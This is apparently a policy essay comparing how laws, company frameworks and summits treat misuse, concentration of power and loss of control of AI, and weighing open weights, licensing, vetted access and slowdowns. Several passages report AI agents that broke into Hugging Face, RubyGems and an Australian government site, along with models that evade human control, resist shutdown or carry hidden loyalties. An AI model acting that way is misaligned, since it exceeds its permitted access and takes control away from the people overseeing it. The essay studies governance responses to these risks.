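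The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. A company has two days if its model helped cause serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of storage. It has ten days for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The five-day deadline applies even if no one is injured, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face should qualify if it involved a model covered by the Code, whereas California's law is much less clear on this. A company would have to report an abuse of power to the AI Office only if it also caused one of these harms, most likely an infringement of fundamental rights.

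Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test models, and require providers to restrict or withdraw them. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers still apply to a company that refuses to sign the Code, because the duties they enforce are in the Act.

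What counts as misuse depends on who writes the law. China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI ban false and harmful information, but also content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system. They protect the government's hold on power and set no comparable limit on the government's use of AI.

### What companies promise to watch for

Company frameworks follow much the same pattern as the Code. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. Each had a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. The framework covered harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, far above California's figures. OpenAI removed persuasion, which an earlier version had tracked.

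Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation in September 2025 to a framework that already covered weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. It also described an early approach to models that might use their reasoning to evade human control. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in its 2025 versions, had thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research. None of the three had a threshold for seizure of power.

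The categories for AI research come closest to covering concentration of power. Companies included them mainly because systems that improve themselves could outpace human control, but Davidson and colleagues think automated research might also let one company get far ahead of its rivals. The safeguards do not reflect this second danger. A framework may require better security once a model can do research, which protects the model from theft but also helps the company keep it to itself.

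Companies address concentration of power in documents other than their safety policies. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, prohibits the model from helping anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. This rule is useful if training makes the model follow it. But it sets no warning level short of catastrophe, such as a test result that would require the company to restrict access or bring in outsiders, and the company's own leaders decide how to train the next model.

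*Safety Security Framework* (2025), a template on METR's website, shows how an imaginary developer could comply with the EU Code. The developer reviews concentration of power, along with economic security and non-human welfare, but does not include it among its "four key" risks. A company that copied the template would roughly meet the Code's requirements, which suggests that company policies may continue to leave concentration of power out of their main risks.

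The table shows which dangers each instrument puts in a ban or a formal category.

| Instrument | Misuse | Concentration or seizure of power | Self-preservation or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, bans | Manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, sexual images without consent | Social scoring and some police surveillance | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, with measurable levels | An example to consider, with no required level | Loss of control, with measurable levels |
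| California's SB 53 | Help with weapons, above 50 casualties or $1 billion | None | Unsupervised attacks and crimes, and evasion of control, above the same figures |
| OpenAI's framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | None | Self-improvement |
| Google DeepMind's framework (September 2025) | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation | None | Automated research, reasoning around human control |
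| Anthropic's policy (2025 versions) | Weapons | None | Automated research |

SB 53 gives these frameworks some legal force by letting the state fine a large developer that breaks its own. The company still writes the thresholds and can change them, as Anthropic did in February 2026, provided it publishes any material change and its reasons within 30 days. The fine may not apply to promises about concentration of power, because the law defines a framework as a plan for managing catastrophic risk. A company that added a category for coups could argue that the state has no authority to enforce that part.

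### Why seizure of power has no threshold

The usual explanation is that nobody can measure the risk of concentrated power by testing a model. A tester can ask a model for help with a virus and grade the answers, but this risk depends on who uses the model, since the same one may be harmless in a hospital and dangerous under a dictator. This is a serious problem for a law like SB 53, which is based on what a model does.

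It is less convincing as a reason to have no threshold at all. Lawmakers can measure the power of companies directly. The EU's Digital Markets Act, for example, presumes that a firm is a "gatekeeper" partly based on its size, such as a market value of €75 billion and 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Code requires companies to set measurable levels for loss of control, even though the 2026 review of 19 studies rated the evidence for self-preservation no higher than "weakly plausible".

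Tests of a model could also cover some routes to a seizure of power. Testers could give a military system unlawful orders from its commander and count how many it carries out. Auditors could plant a hidden loyalty in a copy of a model and see whether a second team finds it. A company could also report how many people can use its best model without restrictions, and whose approval they need. These measures would each capture only part of the risk, just as testing a model's knowledge of viruses captures only part of the risk of a biological attack.

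A second explanation is that other branches of law cover concentration of power, such as competition law for dominant companies and constitutional law for presidents. This is a fair reason to leave market share out of an AI safety law, which would otherwise duplicate the work of better-equipped competition authorities. But murder, extortion and theft were already crimes, and California still included them in SB 53 because AI might commit them in a new way. Secret loyalties are also new, and neither competition authorities nor constitutional courts have a routine way to look for them.

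One possible explanation for the gaps is self-interest, since the people who write the rules are among those the rules would restrain. Companies draft their own frameworks, and an executive is unlikely to propose a threshold that limits his own power. California and the EU both exempt important government activities, but there are legal reasons for this. A US state has little authority over the federal government, and the EU's treaties leave national security to its members. Independent experts led the drafting of the EU Code, and the AI Act does restrict what police forces may do. The exemptions are therefore better evidence of where the gaps are than of anyone's motives.

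These laws mostly leave out concentration of power, probably because they regulate a product. A regulator can ask a developer whether its model could help someone build weapons or hack systems, or whether it could escape human control. Who commands the model and who could refuse an order are questions about institutions. A product safety law mostly doesn't cover them, even if everyone involved means well.

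The Code would be the easiest place to try a threshold, because the EU can revise it without a new statute and the experts who led its drafting wanted a review about every two years. If hidden loyalties became a fifth named risk, signatories would have to define measurable levels of that risk and test their models for it. Market dominance would be a poor candidate, because it can arise from an ordinary model and many chips.

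## How the tiers shape government agendas, budgets and public attention

The European Union will add a fifth risk to its Code only if officials care enough to press for one, and their attention has shifted a good deal since 2023. The shift is clearest in four international summits. Britain devoted the first, in November 2023, to misuse and loss of control. After the fourth, in February 2026, 90 countries endorsed a declaration that mentions neither risk.

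### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), a short paper on the scope of the first summit, at Bletchley Park, limited the agenda to two kinds of risk. One was misuse, such as the use of new AI capabilities in a biological or cyber attack, and the other was loss of control over advanced systems. The paper left misinformation, bias and mass automation to national governments and to bodies such as the OECD, where work had already begun. Neither list included concentration of power.

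The strength of the evidence doesn't explain this choice, because the evidence of bias was already stronger than the evidence of power-seeking by misaligned AI, which Hadshar called "concerning but inconclusive" that year. The officials explained that they didn't want to duplicate work under way elsewhere. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1*, by Michael Frank of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives this explanation some support. The existing forums mostly dealt with other aspects of AI or consisted of advanced economies, and none of the main ones included China.

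Diplomacy narrowed the agenda further. The British paper concerned misuse by "non-state actors", but as Frank pointed out, many people in Washington who worried about AI and cybersecurity were thinking of China. Britain had gone to some trouble to invite China, and a quarrel about Chinese hacking would have undone that effort. So the agenda left out misuse by governments, which accounts for some of the best-documented cases since then. Diplomatic tact probably also helps keep seizure of power off summit agendas, because delegates would have to discuss what their own governments might do.

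Economic concentration came up at Bletchley in a discussion of AI's wider effects on society, but the UK government reported in the chair's statement that participants found misuse, loss of control and sudden leaps in capability "particularly pressing".

At Seoul, six months later, governments issued a declaration that covered innovation and inclusivity as well as safety. China didn't sign it. The most significant result, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, was a set of voluntary promises by OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, the Chinese start-up Zhipu AI and others to write safety frameworks. Sixteen companies agreed to publish the level at which they would consider a risk too high and what they would do if a risk reached it. Governments were also meant to define thresholds, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for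 AI* (2025). But the companies' documents came first, which gave the companies a large say in which risks count.

France renamed the next meeting, held in Paris in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. It divided the work into five strands: public goods, the labour market, culture, global governance, and trust, safety and security. Everything on Bletchley's agenda had to fit into the last of these. In *Leaked*, Transformer published a draft of the final statement a few days early and criticised it for barely mentioning AI risks. The *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) applied only to civil uses of AI, as at earlier summits. This excludes military uses, and therefore most of the argument about coups.

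Fifty-eight countries signed the statement, along with the EU and the African Union, but the United States and Britain refused (Business Standard, 2025). Their complaints were almost opposite. Britain thought the text did too little about national security, while US Vice-President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026), an analysis written before the Paris meeting, urged organisers to keep advanced AI as the theme, or at least as a core track, but India did neither. The New Delhi declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has seven pillars: skills, social empowerment, trustworthy systems, energy efficiency, science, access to AI resources, and economic growth. It does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". Its section on security welcomes "industry-led voluntary measures"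 and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks. The United States, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration, probably because it required so little of them.

Much of the change is due to who hosted the summit and who attended. Most of the 90 countries have no frontier developer, so their governments have more reason to fear being left out than losing control of a system they do not own. Fortune (2026) reported that many people hoped the summit would keep AI's benefits from being concentrated in a handful of American and Chinese companies. In this sense, the New Delhi summit did address concentration of power, but as a problem of access. Cheaper access may help a hospital in Kenya, but it does little to prevent someone from using AI to seize power.

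### Institutes and money

Budgets are harder to sort by tier than agendas. In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce, which it soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce and then turned into the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

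The institute has kept working on loss of control, although its new name suggests a move towards misuse. It launched a £15 million fund for alignment research a few months after the name change, and its testers count the unsanctioned actions that agents take. The new name may have made this work easier to defend, since "security" appeals to ministers who have grown tired of "safety".

The United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. CAISI is to focus on demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, which favours dangers that a laboratory can test. Neither institute's list of risks includes concentration of power. This omission matters because most of the government staff who can examine a frontier model work at these institutes.

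Even with a full set of accounts, spending would be hard to divide between the tiers. When the British institute tests whether a model can take over a simulated company network, it learns what a criminal could do with the model and what an escaped agent could do alone, so the cost of the test could be counted under misuse or loss of control. Spending on concentration of power would be easier to identify, because it would need different staff, such as lawyers and people who know how armies and ministries work.

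### How incidents changed the agenda

Governments have responded faster to events than to summits. The 2026 US order under which companies can choose to give the government early access to advanced models followed reports of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could hack. The administration that issued it is hostile to new AI rules, so the order is good evidence that sceptics are persuaded by a specific, tested capability that an enemy could obviously use.

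Loss of control returned to the top of an international agenda in much the same way. On 23 September 2026, France convened the United Nations Security Council to discuss AI. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the meeting as the Council's first specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI. By then, besides the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier incident at RubyGems, and Anthropic had reported four cases of its own. As the Council met, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that an OpenAI agent had also got into an Australian government website in June and opened non-public files, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

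Earlier Council debates on AI focused on other dangers. In 2023 China warned that the technology should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. In September 2025 UN Secretary-General António Guterres spoke about military misuse, cyberattacks, disinformation and the concentration of technological power, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

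In 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Council that AI could go "very badly" in two ways. People could lose control because AI moves too fast for them to follow or intervene, or a few people could use it to gain power over everyone else. The New Republic's *Tech Bosses Warn U.N. AI Is "Risk to Humanity as a Whole"* quotes his warning that a company or country that trusts only itself with AI "can use that belief to justify almost anything else". The warning applies equally to OpenAI. It was unusual for the head of a leading developer to rank concentrated power equally with loss of control.

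According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, Amodei named a different pair of risks, biological weapons in the hands of terrorists and models that outgrow their developers' ability to control them. The two men covered all three tiers between them, but each covered only two. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, published five priorities the same month, and none of them is concentration of power. Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks* summarises the five.

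| Occasion | Misuse | Concentration of power | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley scope paper, 2023 | Main topic | Absent | Main topic |
| Paris workstreams, February 2025 | At most part of one in five | No strand of its own | At most part of one in five |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | Absent | Only as access to AI resources | Absent |
| Altman at the Security Council, September 2026 | Not one of his two dangers | Main danger | Main danger |
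| Amodei at the Security Council, September 2026 | Main danger | A further concern | Main danger |
| Turing Institute, September 2026 | Cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, threats to democracy | Absent | Misalignment and loss of meaningful human control |

Governments agreed more on the incidents than on how to respond. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, agreed with the companies that they could not be left to prevent a disaster alone. He promised to make control of AI central to Britain's 2027 G20 presidency and to seek a single set of global standards. His French counterpart, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). At a summit in Dublin in October, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the break-ins warning shots and proposed an international body to set standards and certify powerful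 systems. Rai also reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for laws.

The United States opposed any global scheme. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted countries to share good practice and build their own expertise instead. His argument is sound for detailed rules, which could easily be wrong and hard to undo. But it is a poor argument against the fast incident reporting and secure channels for sharing what went wrong that Altman requested, because governments would come to understand the technology through them. The administration accepted part of the case for these measures. Two days after the meeting, it announced a system it had been discussing with China for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. At home, it settled for the voluntary White House accord.

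When governments warn about concentrated power, they usually mean another government's power. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for closer cooperation and better regulation, but he also warned against cliques in technology and major powers that seek "digital hegemony". The American warning about censorship in 2023 was also aimed at other governments.

### The dispute over distraction

As soon as Britain announced the agenda for the Bletchley summit, critics argued that talk of distant catastrophe takes attention away from people whom AI is harming now, and that this suits the companies responsible. On the first day of the summit, the US vice-president, Kamala Harris, described an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm and asked, "is that not existential for him?" Many civil society groups met at the British Library because Britain had not invited them to Bletchley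 Park.

Other objections came from people who were not opposed to science. An editorial in *Nature* that June had called fearmongering about existential risk "not constructive", according to *Big bang, low bar*. A House of Lords committee thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and worried that they would distract policymakers, though it didn't rule out catastrophe. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which cites the committee, adds that both sides of the dispute pay too little attention to poorer countries, where misinformation campaigns did damage before large language models existed.

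The argument about company interests was partly about how to define frontier models. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body in July 2023, they defined them as models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that this was a moving target that left existing models out of governance altogether, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*. Read literally, the definition did exclude existing models, since none of them could exceed the most advanced one. The British government avoided the problem by covering models that "match or exceed" the best available. Critics still had reason to be suspicious, because rules for future models cost a company less today than rules for the models it already sells.

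The later summits give some reason to doubt that concern about distant dangers crowds out present harms. If it did, present harms should have received more attention once loss of control fell off the agenda. Employment did, with a strand of the Paris summit and guidelines on retraining in New Delhi. But the New Delhi declaration doesn't mention bias or discrimination, and investment took up much of the freed space on the agenda. Trade promotion probably distracts legislators from biased algorithms more than warnings about extinction do.

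Events in 2026 make the suspicion about companies' motives harder to judge. Bengio told the Security Council that many people took the companies' warnings for a marketing stunt, and answered that independent experts had confirmed how the agents behaved. Their confirmation establishes that the incidents happened, but doesn't show who gains from the way companies describe them. A company can be right about a danger and still prefer rules that its smaller rivals could not afford. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week or so since their leaders called for a slower pace. The companies' lobbying would be better evidence of their motives, especially when a bill would restrict something they already sell.

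### What the experiments tested

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the distraction argument on members of the public. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, on either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

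Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter. If the critics were right, people who had just read about human extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did.

| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of existential headlines, first test | Effect when repeated in June |
|---|---|---|
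| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which does look like distraction. But Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests some will seem to succeed by chance. After they corrected for this, the fall narrowly missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.051), and it disappeared in the larger June experiment. The only effect in the table that clearly survived the correction was the 0.18 rise, which is in the opposite direction. The headlines did make people more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point out of five.

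Reading about extinction does not seem to make people care less about bias or lost jobs, at least immediately afterwards. The experiments cannot show the effect of years of such coverage. The control group read nothing, so it is hard to separate the effect of reading about existential risk from the effect of reading any news about AI.

A larger difficulty is that participants could rate every danger at ten without giving anything up. A committee that spends its only free afternoon on rogue AI can't spend it on loan algorithms, and a research council can't award the same grant twice. Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'", which is sensible advice for individual readers, but the Bletchley summit, with two days and about 100 seats, had to choose between topics to some extent. The experiments did not test how legislators use their time, what companies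 lobby for or where research money goes, which is what worried many of the critics.

Researchers could measure much of this by counting the hours that legislative committees spent on each risk before and after Bletchley, and by tracking grants in the same way. They would also have to check what happened to the subjects that Britain left to other bodies. If the OECD and national regulators did the work on bias, the result was a division of labour; otherwise, the critics were right about the effect, whatever anyone's motives.

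### What the public worries about

In June 2024, participants in the same experiments thought AI was much more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, but they expected the two to be about equally serious if they happened. The participants came from a paid online panel balanced only for ideology and gender, so they were not a nationally representative sample.

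*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of campaign messages on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. This result doesn't show that existential risk is small, or even that the public is unworried about it. People may believe that AI could kill everyone but not know how a petition would help, while parents worried about their children know what to ask of a school.

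Both sets of results predate the break-ins of summer 2026, which gave people a real example of agents out of control and may have changed the order. A survey Heatmap published that August found that 75 per cent of Americans opposed data centres in their communities. The New Republic took this as a sign that the public disagrees with President Trump about AI. That may be right, but people also object to data centres because of noise, water use and electricity bills, so the figure can't be assigned to any tier.

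Jobs and bias rank high among public concerns in this research, but neither belongs to a tier. A minister who explains AI policy in terms of pathogens, coups and rogue agents will therefore leave out much of what voters ask about, and may struggle to win their support for spending on the risks the tiers do cover.

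## When a measure against one risk increases another

Governments cannot deal with the three tiers of AI risk one at a time, because a measure against one risk usually affects the others and sometimes makes them worse. The conflicts are clearest in five proposals: publishing model weights, merging frontier developers into one project, licensing developers, restricting the strongest capabilities to vetted users, and slowing development.

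### Publishing the weights

The best argument for open-weight models is that they limit the concentration of power. Someone who has downloaded a model keeps it whatever the developer or the government later decides, so an opposition party can't lose its AI the week before an election. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) lists wider decision-making power and a less concentrated market among the benefits of openness. It also notes that outsiders can examine an open model, which matters for the third tier, self-preserving systems. If the model that led the attack on Hugging Face had been open, any well-equipped laboratory could have tested whether it resists shutdown.

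But a developer can't recall a model once it has released it openly. If it discovers a year later that the model helps people make pathogens, it can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. Bengio told the Senate forum in December 2023 that removing the safety protections from Meta's Llama 2 took little effort and a few hundred dollars. He pointed out that governments know where uranium is, whereas nobody would know where all the copies of an open frontier model were or what people were doing with them. Somebody could retrain a copy to put its own survival first, and no regulator could switch off every copy.

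Chip ownership still limits how far publishing a model's weights can spread power, but a campaign group with a few processors is better off with a good model than without one.

One clear advantage of delay is that a company can publish a closed model later but can't withdraw an open one. Bengio wanted a regulator, not a chief executive, to decide on each release. That is sensible for the risk of biological weapons, but it gives the government some control over which AI its opponents can have. It also doesn't cover models that developers release in other countries.

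### One project instead of several

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note by Hadshar and Davidson for the research group Forethought, examines the opposite plan, which would merge the West's frontier AI developers. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches people at most knowledge work. A single project would have no Western rival to beat, so it could spend longer on safety. It would also have fewer systems to defend against thieves, and would probably have help from government security agencies.

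Both benefits are uncertain. Teams inside the project might race each other, and competing companies sometimes make each other safer, for instance by scrutinising rival systems. The effect on China is even harder to predict. Pooling American chips could lengthen the US lead and leave time to slow down later. But China might merge its own developers in response, and a president who had promoted the merger as a way to beat China would find it hard to justify a pause. The weights would be harder to steal but also more valuable, so attacks might be more serious and start earlier.

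The effect on power is easier to predict. No competitor would have both the expertise and the motive to expose a secret loyalty, and the project would have little commercial reason to sell its best model to anyone. It would also be closer to the White House, because the president would have fewer projects to divide his attention among. Its designers could let many companies adapt and sell its models, but a later government could drop these arrangements because they would be, as Forethought notes, "a matter of policy, not competitive survival".

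Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger is "probably net bad", though they stress that they are very unsure. They reached this conclusion partly because they thought it quite feasible to regulate a race between several Western developers. Two years later, the United States has a voluntary accord that nobody can enforce, so the alternative to a merger looks worse than they expected. The danger of a coup is the firmest part of their case, because it follows from how a single project would work and doesn't require a forecast of Chinese policy.

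An international project to build AGI would let other governments object if one president tried to take it over, but there would also be more to gain by taking it over. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that, if progress accelerated enough, the first project to build AGI could turn into a de facto world government without anyone planning it. The soldiers of the country hosting the data centres could reach them before a treaty body had time to meet.

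### Licensing developers

A government could leave several companies in business and require each to get permission. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed that the United States regulate frontier models like aircraft. Outside testers would check them for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block or reverse a release. In 2023, Bengio had asked for a stricter rule that would make developers prove a powerful system was safe, as drug companies must, rather than leave the government to find the fault.

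The same test could cover both misuse and loss of control, and Bengio's version gives the developer a strong reason to look for problems. But Bengio also said that nobody knew how to make advanced AI follow its developers' intentions reliably. His rule, if applied strictly, would therefore stop frontier development until somebody learned how. Amodei's version avoids this by giving officials more discretion to decide which risks are unacceptable.

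Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, objects that this discretion is the plan's single point of failure. In remarks reported in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it. He also thought that regulating companies with large legal teams would let them write the rules and shut others out.

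His second complaint is only partly right. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic's framework would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either have over $500 million in AI revenue or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up would need no licence until it was large, and the paperwork is a minor cost for a company that spends a billion dollars on research. The greater danger is that established companies would shape the tests to suit their own methods. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* argues that a small oligopoly already controls the technology, and that rules set in advance are likely to work better than later antitrust cases. A licence could also carry conditions about power, such as a duty to report who has unrestricted access.

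The complaint about officials is harder to answer. With a licensing law, the administration that tried to cut Anthropic off from military contractors could have threatened the company's whole business. Amodei anticipated this, and wanted to limit the power to his four risks and protect it against political favouritism. But the list in his November proposal, as given in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, includes national security, which is much vaguer than the others and close to the Pentagon's grounds for acting.

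### Access for vetted users

OpenAI already runs a private form of licensing that applies to users. In August 2026 it gave vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.6 with fewer restrictions on hacking, after many of them had found that frontier models often refused their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI later rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to get that rating. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported on 1 September that only a small group of testers would get Astra's most advanced hacking features.

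The case for giving defenders a model first is strong, because finding a flaw takes the same reasoning as writing an attack that exploits it. *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* (O'Shei, 2026) describes a later model that went to vetted defenders, including Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, after OpenAI had used an automated system to find and patch hundreds of weaknesses in the core of the Linux operating system. If criminals had received the model at the same time, they could have attacked before anyone had reviewed the repairs.

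O'Shei worries that the volunteers who maintain the free software large companies rely on may face automated attacks without the tools those companies have. OpenAI has since promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months for open-source maintainers, local governments, community banks and others. The subsidy lowers the price but doesn't change who decides who gets access. Six months may also be about as long as the head start lasts, given how quickly open-weight models catch up in hacking.

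OpenAI decides who counts as a defender, and it has a commercial interest in that decision. Fortune (2026) reported that the company sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. Astra's first testers included the US government, and OpenAI declined to name the other organisations. Secrecy may be justified, because attackers could use a published list to choose which organisations to steal from. But a government could use the same features against journalists or opponents, and outsiders would not know which agency had them. OpenAI could give the list to a court or a legislative committee without publishing it.

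Vetting users does little about a system that acts on its own. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that no customer could use. Restricting access does limit how many copies run and lets the developer withdraw them. But many vetted users run critical infrastructure, where an agent that exceeded its instructions could do more damage than on a hobbyist's computer.

### A coordinated slowdown

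Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. By September he thought a slowdown was necessary. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that companies admit "embedded evaluators", outsiders with much the same access as employees. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments.

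In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers would have something to study. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A slower pace would also help against misuse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman spoke of giving society time to "harden" against new capabilities. The benefit is limited, since criminals would keep the models they already have.

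Amodei says American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, so a delay of a year or two would use up the lead if China continued development. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and prevent the theft of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Those restrictions may be necessary, but they make an agreement with China harder to reach. China's *Global Times*, quoted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called the plan an attempt to impose "regulatory monopolies".

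Amodei promised that developers would not lose their "commercial advantage" in a coordinated slowdown. Competition lawyers worry about exactly that. American law normally condemns an agreement between competitors to limit output without asking whether they had a good reason. Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) applies this rule to a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models until somebody has dealt with the danger.

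AI companies that each decide for themselves whether to pause face little legal risk, but they have little reason to expect the others to follow. If they sign a contract to pause, a court may treat it as an illegal restriction of output. The commitments, verification and penalties that make a pause work also prove that an agreement exists. A safety defence might well fail, because the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that competition on price would endanger the public. Felstead doesn't want a general exemption for AI companies, because they could use it as cover for ordinary collusion.

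The cleanest solution is for Congress to order the slowdown, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines such a law. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

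A wait of this kind could reduce the concentration of power by slowing down a company that had automated its own research and letting rivals catch up. It would protect the leaders mainly if it also held back the companies behind them. But a developer could describe ordinary research as safety work, so the rule would need evaluators who can tell the difference. If the law exempted military projects, the state would keep advancing its own AI while other developers had to wait.

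Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. A ban that held would remove the worst dangers in the second and third tiers, but it would require more intrusive monitoring than a waiting period, and for much longer.

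### The five measures compared

| Measure | Misuse | Concentration or seizure of power | Self-preservation and loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Worse, because users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies | Somewhat better, because no supplier or ruler can cut users off, though owners of chips keep an advantage | Probably worse, because nobody can stop every copy, though outsiders can study the model |
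| Merge into one project | Probably better, because fewer systems hold weights that criminals could steal | Worse, because no rival can expose abuses and one government is close to the project | Unclear, because domestic racing would fall but racing with China might increase |
| License developers | Better, because testers can block a dangerous release | Mixed, because officials can restrain companies but also punish those that refuse them | Better if the tests cover models in internal use, because the danger can start there |
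| Restrict access to vetted users | Better for some months, because defenders can repair weaknesses first | Worse, because the developer chooses the users and the state is among the first | Little change, because vetting users does not restrain the system |
| Slow down together | Somewhat better, because defenders gain time, though existing models remain available | Mixed, because rivals can catch up but an agreement can hide collusion | Better if China also slows or stays behind, because researchers gain time to correct faults |

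Of these measures, only publishing a model's weights clearly reduces the concentration of power, and it does so by giving up the control that the others depend on. The others work by letting a company or an official refuse something to someone, which gives that company or official more power.

### Bengio's laboratories and the off-switch

In 2023, Bengio responded to this conflict by proposing a middle course between open release and a single closed system. Governments would fund several non-profit frontier laboratories in different liberal democracies. The laboratories would share information and work on alignment and on defences against misuse. If one laboratory's AI escaped control or fell into the wrong hands, the others could help defend everybody else.

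He also wanted each frontier system to have a secure "one-way off-switch" that a regulator could use, presumably one that could stop the system but not give it orders. A developer might be unscrupulous, or might earn too much from a dangerous system to turn it off. Bengio did not think a regulator was enough, and suggested a board with independent academics and representatives of civil society and other countries.

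Suppose the president of a country with one of these laboratories loses an election and decides to stay. He could use the switch to turn off the AI that newspapers, courts and opposition-run cities depend on while leaving the army's running. He might only need to threaten this, because companies would know that he could end their business in an afternoon. The switch is still much less dangerous than command of the systems themselves, because it doesn't give him a loyal army.

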